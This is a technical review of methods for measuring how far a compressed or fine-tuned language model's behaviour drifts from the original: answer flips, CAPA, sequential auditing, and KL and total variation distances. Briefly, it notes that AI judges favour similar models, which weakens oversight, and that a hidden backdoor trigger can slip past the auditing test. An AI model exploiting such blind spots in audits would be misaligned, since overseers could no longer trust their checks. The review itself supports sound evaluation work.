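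Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how much this matters by running 500 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the weights unchanged. Processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most probable next token on 1.0% of prompts. Attention is the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, and replacing a modern attention kernel with a textbook version changed the most probable next token on 8.0% of prompts, although the two versions agree almost perfectly at higher precision. The changes were concentrated on prompts where the two most probable tokens were nearly tied. These figures cover only one token per prompt, and a long reply has many more chances to diverge.

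This problem particularly affects comparisons between a 16-bit original and a 4-bit copy, because the two often need different kernels. Part of the measured difference may come from the software rather than from the rounded weights. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar problem with hosted models. Some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and services that pass requests on to several providers could serve differently quantised copies under the same name, so two runs of "the original" may use different models.

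The prompt template, the chat format and the version of the test software can cause larger differences. The template is the wording around each question, such as "Answer with a single letter". The chat format is the set of hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and a modified copy may come with different ones. The test software, or harness, extracts the answer from the reply, and a new version might accept "The answer is B" where the old one required a bare "B". These differences don't average out over many items, because they affect every item in a consistent way. All three therefore have to be identical for both models, which limits the use of saved answers. If the harness has changed since the original model took the test, the developer has to run the original again or at least re-grade its saved replies.

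To measure the noise floor, a developer runs the original model twice, varying the same conditions that will vary in the real comparison. If the modified copy will run on another day with a different batch size, the second run of the original should too. Repeating a greedy run under identical conditions could give zero flips, and any harmless rounding difference in the real comparison would then look like a change in the model. If the template has to change, running the original with both templates shows how much of the difference comes from the template.

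### A test that can stop early

A developer who wants to know only whether one kind of behaviour has shifted may not need to fix the number of items in advance. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that processes prompts in small batches and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needs only the models' replies, so an outside auditor can use it on a hosted model.

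Both models answer each prompt, and a scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network then bets that it can tell the two models' scores apart. The auditor starts with an imaginary fortune of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $b$ is the score of the original model's reply, $b'$ is the score of the modified model's reply, and $\phi$ is the value the network assigns to a score. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how large a shift the auditor will accept. The network is trained only on earlier batches, so each bet is fixed before its result is known. When the fortune reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance.

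Suppose the network gives harmless replies a value of 0.2 and toxic ones −0.2, and the tolerance is zero. A prompt on which only the modified model is toxic multiplies the fortune by 1.4, and one on which only the original is toxic multiplies it by 0.6. If only the modified model is toxic on 20% of prompts and only the original on 5%, the fortune grows by about 4% per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 72 prompts. If the two cases are equally common, the fortune tends to shrink.

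If the true shift is within the tolerance, no betting strategy can make the fortune grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of it ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every batch without raising the false alarm rate above 5%, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test until it gives a positive result would increase that rate.

Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero and tested three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on unsafe replies and saved ten versions during training. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected even the versions closest to the original Llama 3 model almost 80% of the time, and the more strongly altered versions needed fewer prompts. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original with itself using different random seeds.

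They also fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3, each on a different set of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as turning code into text. All five became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a copy deliberately trained to refuse less. They set the tolerance at a noise floor, the distance between the original model and itself under different sampling settings. With this tolerance and 4,000 prompts, the test detected the change in all five copies every time.

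In a translation experiment, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompts. The examples raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 0.168 to 0.177. The multilingual model Aya-23-8B scored 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. But Aya is a different model with a much higher score, so this result is little evidence of how well the test detects subtle changes from fine-tuning or compression.

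The sequential test needs few prompts mostly because the shifts are large. In the invented toxicity example, the share of toxic replies rises by 15 points and 25% of replies flip, so the ordinary paired formula also gives a sample size of only about 80 prompts. The sequential test's main advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the shift in advance.

The test's tolerance is hard to choose because the measured distance between two models depends on how much difference the network finds. Richter and colleagues' estimates for the more strongly altered models kept rising until they had used all their prompts. An auditor should therefore estimate the tolerance with about as much data as the test itself will use. The test also compares only the overall distributions of scores, so a copy like the reshuffled one in the quiz example, whose gains and losses cancel out, would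 pass. Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. If the fortune never reaches 20, the auditor has failed to find a shift but hasn't proved that there is none.

### Smaller benchmarks

Dropping most of a benchmark's items also saves money. According to Hugging Face, tinyBenchmarks (2024) cut MMLU from 14,000 items to 100 and still estimated a model's score with an error of about 2%. Researchers reduced the computation for HELM, a large suite from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models.

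tinyBenchmarks selects items with item response theory, which uses the same kind of rising curve as the formula for capabilities. The answers of many earlier models show how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. A small set of "anchor" items then represents the rest. A new model's answers to the anchors indicate its ability, and the curves predict how it would have done on the other items.

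Ndzomga uses a simpler rule for agents, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share $p$ of agents solve a task, the information it provides about ability is proportional to $p(1 - p)$, which is 0.25 for a task that half of them solve but only 0.09 for one that 90% solve. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. It was useless on an eighth because only four tasks fell within the range.

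The reduced benchmark's rankings stayed close to the full rankings, with an average correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the same order) and a minimum of 0.87. Predictions of the actual scores were less dependable, especially for agents that ran on unfamiliar software. Ndzomga therefore advises using a reduced benchmark only to report rankings, and considers the method inappropriate for claims about absolute ability.

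These experiments compared different models or agents, not a model with its modified copy. An error of two points hardly matters when the models in a ranking are ten points apart, but it is larger than many of the changes that compression causes. Part of the error cancels out when both models answer the same subset, because a subset that overstates the original's score will probably overstate the copy's too. But with 100 items and 10% flips, the smallest detectable change under the paired formula is still 8.5 points.

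A more basic problem is that these methods choose items by how well they separate earlier models. If those models' scores in Swahili always rose and fell with their scores in English, the Swahili items would look redundant, and a selection method could drop nearly all of them. Fine-tuning on English legal texts might then damage the copy's Swahili and leave its English intact. The subset would miss the damage because the copy's Swahili scores would no longer follow its English scores. Ndzomga's rule can also miss damage, because it discards any task that more than 70% of agents solved. A copy that starts to fail at easy tasks could therefore keep its full score.

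If an alteration lowers ability evenly across all subjects, items of medium difficulty are a good choice because success rates on them change the most. But the developer rarely knows in advance that the loss will be even. A random subset is safer because it isn't biased towards any kind of change, and the paired formula gives its error directly. Ndzomga found random subsets unreliable for ranking agents. On one web-browsing benchmark, the correlation with the full ranking ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on the draw. This is less of a problem when comparing two models on the same items. With a flip rate of 10%, 2,000 random MMLU items can detect a change of about 2 points. All 14,000 can detect a change of about three quarters of a point, but they take seven times the compute.

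## Counting the answers that changed

Answer flips, which set the sample size in the paired formula, are also a distance metric. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, scored compressed copies of BERT, an early language model, on their "loyalty" to the original's labels and probabilities. Dutta and colleagues later introduced answer flips for compressed chat models.

### Many flips, little change in accuracy

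The experiments used models from two families, Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Yi (6 and 34 billion), compressed with six quantisation schemes. Each scheme uses one of four rounding methods (LLM.int8(), GPTQ, AWQ or SmoothQuant) at 8 or 4 bits, and some also round the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. On seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and word prediction, accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit original's.

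Dutta and colleagues summarise these results as flips of up to 13.6%, but some individual results were higher. The 4-bit version of LLM.int8() flipped up to 16% of answers on MMLU, and flips reached 30% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. Only 8-bit GPTQ, which leaves the intermediate values alone, caused almost no flips. Pruning also caused flips, which rose almost linearly on MMLU as the researchers removed more of the last layers of Llama2-13b, even at stages where accuracy had not changed.

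These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the figures by 19% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and by 43% on MMLU, so a flip rate of 10% on MMLU means about 14% of answers changed.

To find out whether flips go along with worse replies, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversation tasks, on a scale of ten. The quantised copies lost about 5% of the score for Llama2-70b and 1.5% for Yi-34b. In the larger models, flips on MMLU correlated well with these losses, so the researchers consider flips a reasonable proxy for MT-Bench quality. The results for Llama2-70b-chat, whose original scored 7.43, show how far that goes:

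| Copy | Right MMLU answers changed | Wrong MMLU answers changed | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 7.06 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 3.1% | 8.2% | 7.00 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 3.7% | 9.5% | 6.80 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 3.8% | 9.5% | 6.94 |
| LLM.int8(), 4-bit | 5.0% | 13.2% | 7.02 |

The 8-bit GPTQ copy had almost no flips and lost the least, scoring 7.23. But the 4-bit LLM.int8() copy changed the most answers and still scored higher than the other two 4-bit copies. The same happened with Yi-34b. GPT-4's grades are also noisy. One 8-bit copy of Llama2-13b scored 0.35 points higher than the original, which is close to the size of several losses in the table. The flip count identified the nearly lossless copy, but this evidence doesn't show that it can rank the others.

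### Why gains and losses nearly balance

One would expect compression to make a model lose more right answers than it gains, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 such questions correctly and rounding changes 5% of all answers at random, the model loses 30 right answers and gains about 7.

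Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance by the probability margin, the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best options. Rounding shifts probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with small margins, as it does with near-tied tokens in greedy decoding. Margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama2-70b-chat on MMLU, they average 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore change about 2.5 times as often as right ones in the table above. Across all five models the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 4.9, and it is below 2 for every copy of the smallest Llama model, so "twice as often or more" is only a rule of thumb.

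Wrong answers change at a higher rate than right ones, which narrows the gap between answers lost and answers gained but doesn't close it. Suppose again that the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and apply the rates of the 4-bit LLM.int8() copy. The copy loses 5.0% of the 600 right answers, or 30, and changes 13.2% of the 400 wrong ones, or 53. If a third of those 53 become correct, the copy gains 18 and its accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Gains would equal losses only if 30 of the 53 became correct. The true share is usually above a third, because a changed answer tends to move to the model's second choice and the wrong options aren't all equally plausible. The remaining drop in accuracy is small enough to be mistaken for no change.

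Two later studies with a shared first author support this explanation for rounding, although both used small models. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses among given options instead of writing text. The original model's margins alone predicted which decisions would change in a 4-bit copy, with an AUROC of 0.91. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, replaced the rounding error in Qwen3-0.6B with random noise of the same average size. Their five noisy copies changed 45% to 68% of answers, and the 4-bit copy changed 51%, so rounding seems to act much like a random disturbance.

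Flip rates are harder to predict from margins after pruning than after quantisation. Khan and Tiwari's predictions were within 1.1 points of the actual rate for quantised copies, but were off by up to 9 points for copies with deleted layers or weights. A developer can therefore use the original model's margins to find the answers most at risk from quantisation, but shouldn't rely on them for pruning.

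### What a flip count depends on

Research from 2026 has confirmed that accuracy can hide changed answers in newer models. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* compared five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters at several precisions and found no accuracy drop above 3.1 points. Khan and T asked two copies of Qwen3-0.6B 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 6-bit copy got 49.8% right and the 8-bit copy 49.5%, but they gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the share of differing answers was 9.8%.

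Rababah and colleagues also found shifts behind stable accuracy, in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that they quantised to between 8 and 2 bits. Their measure is correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right. If both are 60% accurate, it can lie anywhere between 20% and 60%. It adds no information for someone who already has the flips and the two accuracies, since

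$$\text{flips} = A_o + A_m - 2 \times \text{correctness agreement}$$

where $A_o$ and $A_m$ are the accuracies of the original and the modified model.

Published flip counts are hard to compare because authors define flips differently. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026), which studies models that also process images, keeps the definition used by Dutta and colleagues. Khan and T count every changed answer, including one wrong option replaced by another. They also compare the 6-bit copy with an 8-bit copy, which answers 5.0% of questions differently from the 16-bit original. A model that gets half its questions wrong also probably has many narrow margins. The 15.8% is therefore a poor guide to what 6-bit rounding does to a large model. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually had fewer flips.

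The choice of questions matters too. The 4-bit version of LLM.int8() that flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU flipped only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Khan and Tiwari saw a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions:

| Alteration of Laya | Decisions changed, questions like those in training | Decisions changed, public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit rounding | 1.3% | 5.9% |
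| 4-bit rounding | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |

Rerunning the original model with other batch sizes changed none of 2,294 decisions, so noise can't explain the gap. Laya scores close to chance on the public questions, so its margins there are probably narrow, and a more capable model might show a smaller gap. Even so, developers who count flips only on the kind of question they trained for may badly underestimate the change elsewhere.

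A low flip count can also hide a real change. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-bit model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, but the scores behind the answers could still move towards the scores the model gives when the picture is replaced with averaged image data. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, deleting six layers changed less than 1% of decisions on familiar questions, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 5.9% to 39.2%. A company that sends low-confidence cases to a human would notice that change. Distances between output distributions, such as KL divergence, can detect such changes.

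### CAPA: agreement beyond chance

The number of possible flips shrinks as accuracy rises. If two models are both 98% accurate, flips can't exceed 4%, even if the models make entirely different mistakes. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrects for this. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account:

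$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{obs}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer according to its own probabilities. For every question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then takes the average over all questions:

$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} p_1(o_i)\, p_2(o_i)$$

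Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $i$ of question $x$.

The chance agreement $c_{exp}$ is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach:

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{k_x - 1}$$

Here $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and $k_x$ is the number of options. The first product is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they then pick the same wrong option, which is 1/3 when there are four options. CAPA is 0 if the models agree only as often as expected by chance, and it approaches 1 as they come to agree on every question with full confidence.

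If the probabilities aren't available, each model's chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0. This gives the discrete version, which needs only the saved answers. Suppose that an original and a modified model answer 1,000 four-option questions as follows:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 660 |
| Only the original right | 40 |
| Only the modified model right | 40 |
| Both wrong, same option | 200 |
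| Both wrong, different options | 60 |

Both models are 70% accurate, so accuracy hasn't changed. Flips come to 80 questions, or 8%. The models chose the same option on 660 + 200 questions, so the observed agreement is 0.86. The chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.52, and

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{0.86 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.71$$

CAPA extends error consistency, a score previously used to compare image classifiers with people. Error consistency considers only whether each answer is right or wrong, so the 60 questions with different wrong options count as agreement. Observed agreement is therefore 0.92, and chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which gives an error consistency of 0.81. The two scores differ by 0.10 because they treat wrong answers differently.

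Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to study what happens when language models grade or train one another. In one experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from up to 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between CAPA and the marks averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

In another experiment, they trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones. The strong model improved more when the two were less alike at the start. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

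### CAPA as a measure of change

None of these results is about the distance between an original model and its modified copy. A simple check for that use is to compare a model with itself. The discrete version passes because a model that repeats all its answers has an observed agreement of 1 and a score of 1.

When CAPA is computed from probabilities, a model compared with itself doesn't necessarily score 1. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the other three on every question. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Its chance agreement is also 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is 0, the score of two unrelated models. Goel and colleagues prove that the score is always below 1 when the probabilities are below 1, and they don't consider this a problem for their purposes. But a developer who wants to measure change has to compute the original model's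 score against itself first, then compare the modified model's score with that baseline.

A modified model can score above even this reference value. For example, suppose a test has two four-option questions. On the first, the original gives the right option a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly. On the second, it gives one wrong option 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. Its CAPA with itself is 0.50. If fine-tuning keeps both chosen answers the same but raises their probabilities to 1, the modified model scores 0.70 against the original, so it appears to resemble the original more than the original resembles itself. A developer could mistake this serious overconfidence for stability.

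The discrete version avoids this error by ignoring confidence, but it still depends on accuracy. In the worked example, 14% of answers changed in some way and CAPA was 0.71. If both models were 90% accurate and the same 14% of answers had changed, chance agreement would rise to about 0.81 and CAPA would fall to 0.25. The lower score suits a study of shared mistakes, because the second pair would have few mistakes in common. But users of a supposed drop-in replacement would see equally many changed answers in both cases, so the plain share of changed answers is the better measure for them. Discrete CAPA is a useful addition for comparing benchmarks of different difficulty, and it can be calculated from the same saved answers.

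### Free-text answers

Chat users mostly get free text, which has no fixed options to compare. The strictest method is exact match, which counts two answers as the same only if they are identical strings. It works well when the test software can extract a short answer, such as a number. But comparing only the final numbers on a maths problem undercounts change, because the modified model can reach the same number by faulty reasoning.

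Exact match overcounts changes in longer answers because it treats rewording as a change, as happened with the replies from Kaya's 8-bit copies. This is one reason Dutta and colleagues leave changes between wrong answers out of their flip count.

Goel and colleagues give a version of CAPA for exact match that sets chance agreement to the product of the two models' accuracies, because unrelated models would almost never produce the same wrong string. If both models are 70% accurate and their observed agreement is 0.86, the score is 0.73. If the modified model then words a tenth of the 660 shared right answers differently, the score drops to 0.60, even though the answers are no worse.

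Semantic similarity is meant to ignore such rewording. A typical method uses a separate model to turn each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the two lists match. But replies can be similar in wording and topic and still contradict each other. On an MT-Bench question about what happens to a satellite's orbit when the satellite slows down, the 16-bit Llama2-70b-chat answered that the radius increases, and its 8-bit copy answered that it decreases. A similarity score could easily undercount that change, because both replies discuss the same orbit in much the same terms. It could also overcount a change of style, such as giving the same advice as a list instead of a paragraph. Goel and colleagues limited their study to multiple-choice similarity partly because existing text metrics are sensitive to syntax and style, whether or not they use a language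 model.

A language model can also judge the replies. If it grades each one separately, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, the difference in grades measures capability and misses any change between two equally good replies. It may also miss losses in quality. GPT-4 graded the 8-bit and 4-bit LLM.int8() copies of Llama2-70b-chat only about 0.4 points below the original, while Dutta and colleagues found problems in the copies' replies to about 30 prompts. Either GPT-4 overlooked errors or the researchers were stricter than most users would be. Asking the judge whether two replies amount to the same answer measures change more directly, but the result then depends on which differences the judge counts as meaningful.

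Because judges favour models similar to themselves, the choice of judge matters. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, accepted 71% of the free-text answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 51% correctly. A judge from the same family as the original model might therefore overlook mistakes that it shares with a modified copy, and score a copy too low if fine-tuning has made it less like the rest of the family.

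Giving judges reference answers reduces the problem. Goel and colleagues also gave five judges the correct option for each question and took the majority verdict, which produced a ranking of models close to the multiple-choice ranking. When a question has a correct answer, the developer can therefore compare free-text replies by counting flips. Advice, stories and refusals usually have no single correct answer, so the developer also needs to measure the judge's noise floor by having it compare two replies from the original model.

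## Distances between output distributions after quantisation and pruning

To measure the distance between output distributions, an evaluator runs the original and compressed models on the same text and compares the probabilities they give to every possible next token at each position. This doesn't require questions with an answer key, as measuring answer flips does, or a judge, as comparing free text does. The text can be anything, including the kind of writing a company's users ask for, and a single page provides hundreds of comparisons.

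### Three distances for a single token

Suppose a text begins "The meeting is on" and the vocabulary has only three words:

| Next word | Original model, $p$ | Modified model, $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Tuesday | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Friday | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)| = \frac{1}{2}(0.1+0+0.1) = 0.1$$

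Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, interpret this distance as the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 0.1 moves from Monday to Friday, and the remaining 0.9 is the overlap. Helcig and colleagues reported the overlap for the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.3-70B.

KL divergence compares the logarithms of the probabilities and weights each word by how often the original model would choose it:

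$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = 0.109 + 0 - 0.069 = 0.040 \text{ nats}$$

KL divergence is the average amount by which the original model's log-probability for the next word exceeds the modified model's, when that word is sampled from the original model.

KL has no upper limit, and a single unlikely word can dominate it. Suppose the modified model instead gives Friday almost no probability, so that the three probabilities are 0.6666, 0.3333 and 0.0001. The total variation is still about 0.1, but KL rises to 0.60 nats, 15 times its previous value. If Friday's probability were zero, KL would be infinite.

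Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \frac{1}{2}D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

In the table's example this is 0.011 nats, or 0.016 with base-2 logarithms, which put the measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Like total variation, and unlike KL, it gives the same result whichever model comes first. Qamar and colleagues prefer these two measures to KL because they are symmetric and bounded.

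None of the three distances shows directly whether the most probable word has changed. In the table, Monday is still the most probable word, so there is no token flip despite a total variation of 0.1. In the earlier example, where "is" and "has" swap probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, the token flips at a total variation of only 0.01.

### From one token to a whole text

The evaluator chooses texts, either existing documents or replies that the original model wrote to typical prompts. Both models then process these texts under teacher forcing, and the evaluator averages the distances over all positions and calculates the share of positions with a token flip.

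The original model only has to process the texts once, however many copies are tested, but saving its probabilities takes a lot of space. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) used a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, whose full output takes about 485 kilobytes per position, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a million positions. Keeping only the 60 most probable tokens reduces this to less than half a gigabyte. For chat models, they also tried averaging the distance over the reply alone, since the model never has to write the prompt.

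The texts need a quick check for repetition before use. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) had chat models continue raw text with greedy decoding, and nearly every continuation by the Gemma models got stuck in a repetitive loop. In these loops, a given KL divergence came with only about a tenth as many token flips as usual, so Felicio discarded those texts.

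### Why perplexity can stay the same

Perplexity also requires one pass through a text, but at each position it uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next. If the next word in the example is Tuesday, both models gave it 0.3, so perplexity doesn't reflect the 10 points of probability that moved from Monday to Friday.

Changes in the probabilities of the actual tokens can also cancel out, leaving perplexity the same. Suppose the original model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of 0.5, and the modified model gives them 0.25 and 1. The product is 0.25 in both cases, so both models have a perplexity of 2.

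Dutta and colleagues plotted how quantisation changed the log-probability of each token in a Wikipedia text, and the changes looked like noise scattered evenly around zero. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability, so even a large amount of such noise leaves it unchanged, while the quality of generated text declines. They consider noise a good analogy for compression but aren't sure it's an accurate description.

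### How many tokens a given distance changes

A distance of 0.05 means little to someone who wants to know how often a compressed model will write something different. Felicio measured how distances relate to token flips in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations came from nine families:

- four kinds of weight quantisation or cache quantisation: plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, and rounding of the stored values that a model reuses while it writes
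- three methods that prune individual weights: magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest ones, and the more selective Wanda and SparseGPT
- removal of whole layers
- random noise added to the weights, as a comparison

The five text collections were maths problems, exam questions, a mix of maths problems with exam questions translated into Portuguese, and two sets of Wikipedia articles, one continued by the model and the other left as written.

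Total variation was close to the share of token flips. The median ratio of token flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.05 therefore suggests that about 5% of tokens flip, with a likely range of 4.5% to 6.5%. The overlaps for the two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.3-70B imply total variations of about 0.046 and 0.038, so greedy decoding should choose a different token at roughly 5% and 4% of positions, respectively.

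A simplified case shows why the ratio should be near one. Suppose only two tokens have nonzero probability at each position, and the top token's probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The alteration moves that probability by 0.05, up or down with equal chance, so the total variation is 0.05. Only positions where the top token had less than 0.55 can flip. These are a tenth of all positions, and the probability falls in half of them, so 5% of tokens flip, which equals the total variation.

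Real text differs from this case in two ways that roughly offset each other. Near-ties are more common than an even spread implies, which produces more flips, but less probable tokens also gain and lose probability without causing flips. Felicio reproduced the measured ratios with a mean error of 4.2% by treating each alteration as random noise in the logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. This fits Khan and T's finding that random noise of the same size changed about as many answers as 4-bit rounding.

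The ratio isn't guaranteed, however. If the top token changes, total variation at that position must be at least half the gap between the two leading probabilities, but this bound would allow several times more flips than Felicio observed. A modification that mainly affected positions where the top two tokens were nearly tied could therefore change many more tokens than its total variation suggests.

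### Why KL needs a conversion factor

KL is harder to translate into token flips because it grows with the square of a small change, while the gap between the two leading tokens, which decides whether a token flips, changes in proportion. In the example, moving 1 percentage point of probability from Monday to Friday gives a KL of 0.00055 nats. Moving 2 points gives 0.0021 nats, nearly four times as much, while total variation doubles. KL grows this way because it has its minimum, zero, where the two distributions are identical, so its slope there is zero.

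Token flips therefore grow roughly with the square root of KL:

$$\text{token flips} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

For a given model and text, all nine families lay within 5.5% of the same curve on average. Layer removal deviated most, with slightly fewer flips than the curve predicted from its KL. The relation held from 0.001 to about 0.25 nats, which covers 8-bit to 5-bit rounding and most 4-bit copies. It did not hold at 2 bits, where 94% to 100% of tokens flipped.

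Because of the square-root relationship, KL falls by a larger proportion than token flips do. Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Their KL was 29% to 57% of the KL from ordinary 4-bit rounding, but they had 55% to 77% as many token flips.

A more serious problem is that the KL alone does not determine how many tokens flip, because the conversion factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across combinations of model and text. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so a KL of 0.04 nats could correspond to 0.130 × 0.2 = 2.6% of tokens flipping or to 0.565 × 0.2 = 11.3%.

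Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have an average KL of 0.04. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.04, so the average of the square roots is 0.2. In the second, four tokens have a KL of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average of the square roots is 0.04. If the chance of a flip at each position is proportional to the square root of its KL, the second text will have a fifth as many flips as the first. Maths solutions resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the change, while ordinary prose is closer to the first. For the same model, the choice of text alone changed the factor by 1.6 to 2.6 times.

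Although Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded and symmetric, it has the same problem because it also grows with the square of a small change. The typical ratio of flips to the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence varied 3.6-fold across models and texts, compared with 4.0-fold for KL and 1.33-fold for total variation.

### Comparing numbers from different reports

An engineer who chooses between two compressed models often has to rely on distances from their publishers. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose token flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often a measure assigned the smaller distance to the copy with more flips:

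| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore adequate for ranking copies within a single report. Across reports, it puts about one pair in nine in the wrong order, while total variation rarely does. Felicio recommends that engineers who can run both models count token flips on their own prompts, because this takes no more work than computing a distance.

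Most of this analysis took shape after the data were in, so the predictions that Felicio fixed in advance carry extra weight. They concerned a new collection of Python code and eight of the same models:

| Prediction | Models for which it held (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Flips grow roughly as the square root of KL | 8 |
| Typical ratio of flips to total variation lies between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 |
| Ratio of total variation to the square root of each token's KL stays in its earlier range | 4 |
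| A formula predicts the conversion factor to within 15% | 3 |
| Every alteration family lies within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 |

The permitted range for total variation was wide, but the ratios were all between 0.98 and 1.05. The last prediction was stricter than the claim it tested, which was about averages over models. Only 38% of the earlier combinations would have passed it. Even so, individual families missed the KL curve on code by up to 43%. They missed by at most 18% when measured against total variation, but Felicio made that comparison only after seeing the failure.

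Felicio made a second set of predictions for three models from outside the study, including copies that ran on real low-precision software instead of a simulation. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of 38 such copies. On code, however, the ratio was about 0.91 for the typical copy of Mistral-Nemo, below the range Felicio predicted, and it just missed that range for a second model. When Felicio used the ratio from one text to predict flips on another, the typical error was 10% to 16%, compared with 34% to 53% for KL. Copies in FP8, an 8-bit number format, mostly produced invalid outputs, so the study has no result for them.

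These results apply to compression. Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general or distillation, and warns that the ratio has to be checked for those. The ratio depends on the alteration acting like random noise, but training moves the outputs in a chosen direction. The figures also come from teacher forcing, so they don't show how changed tokens add up when a model generates text on its own.

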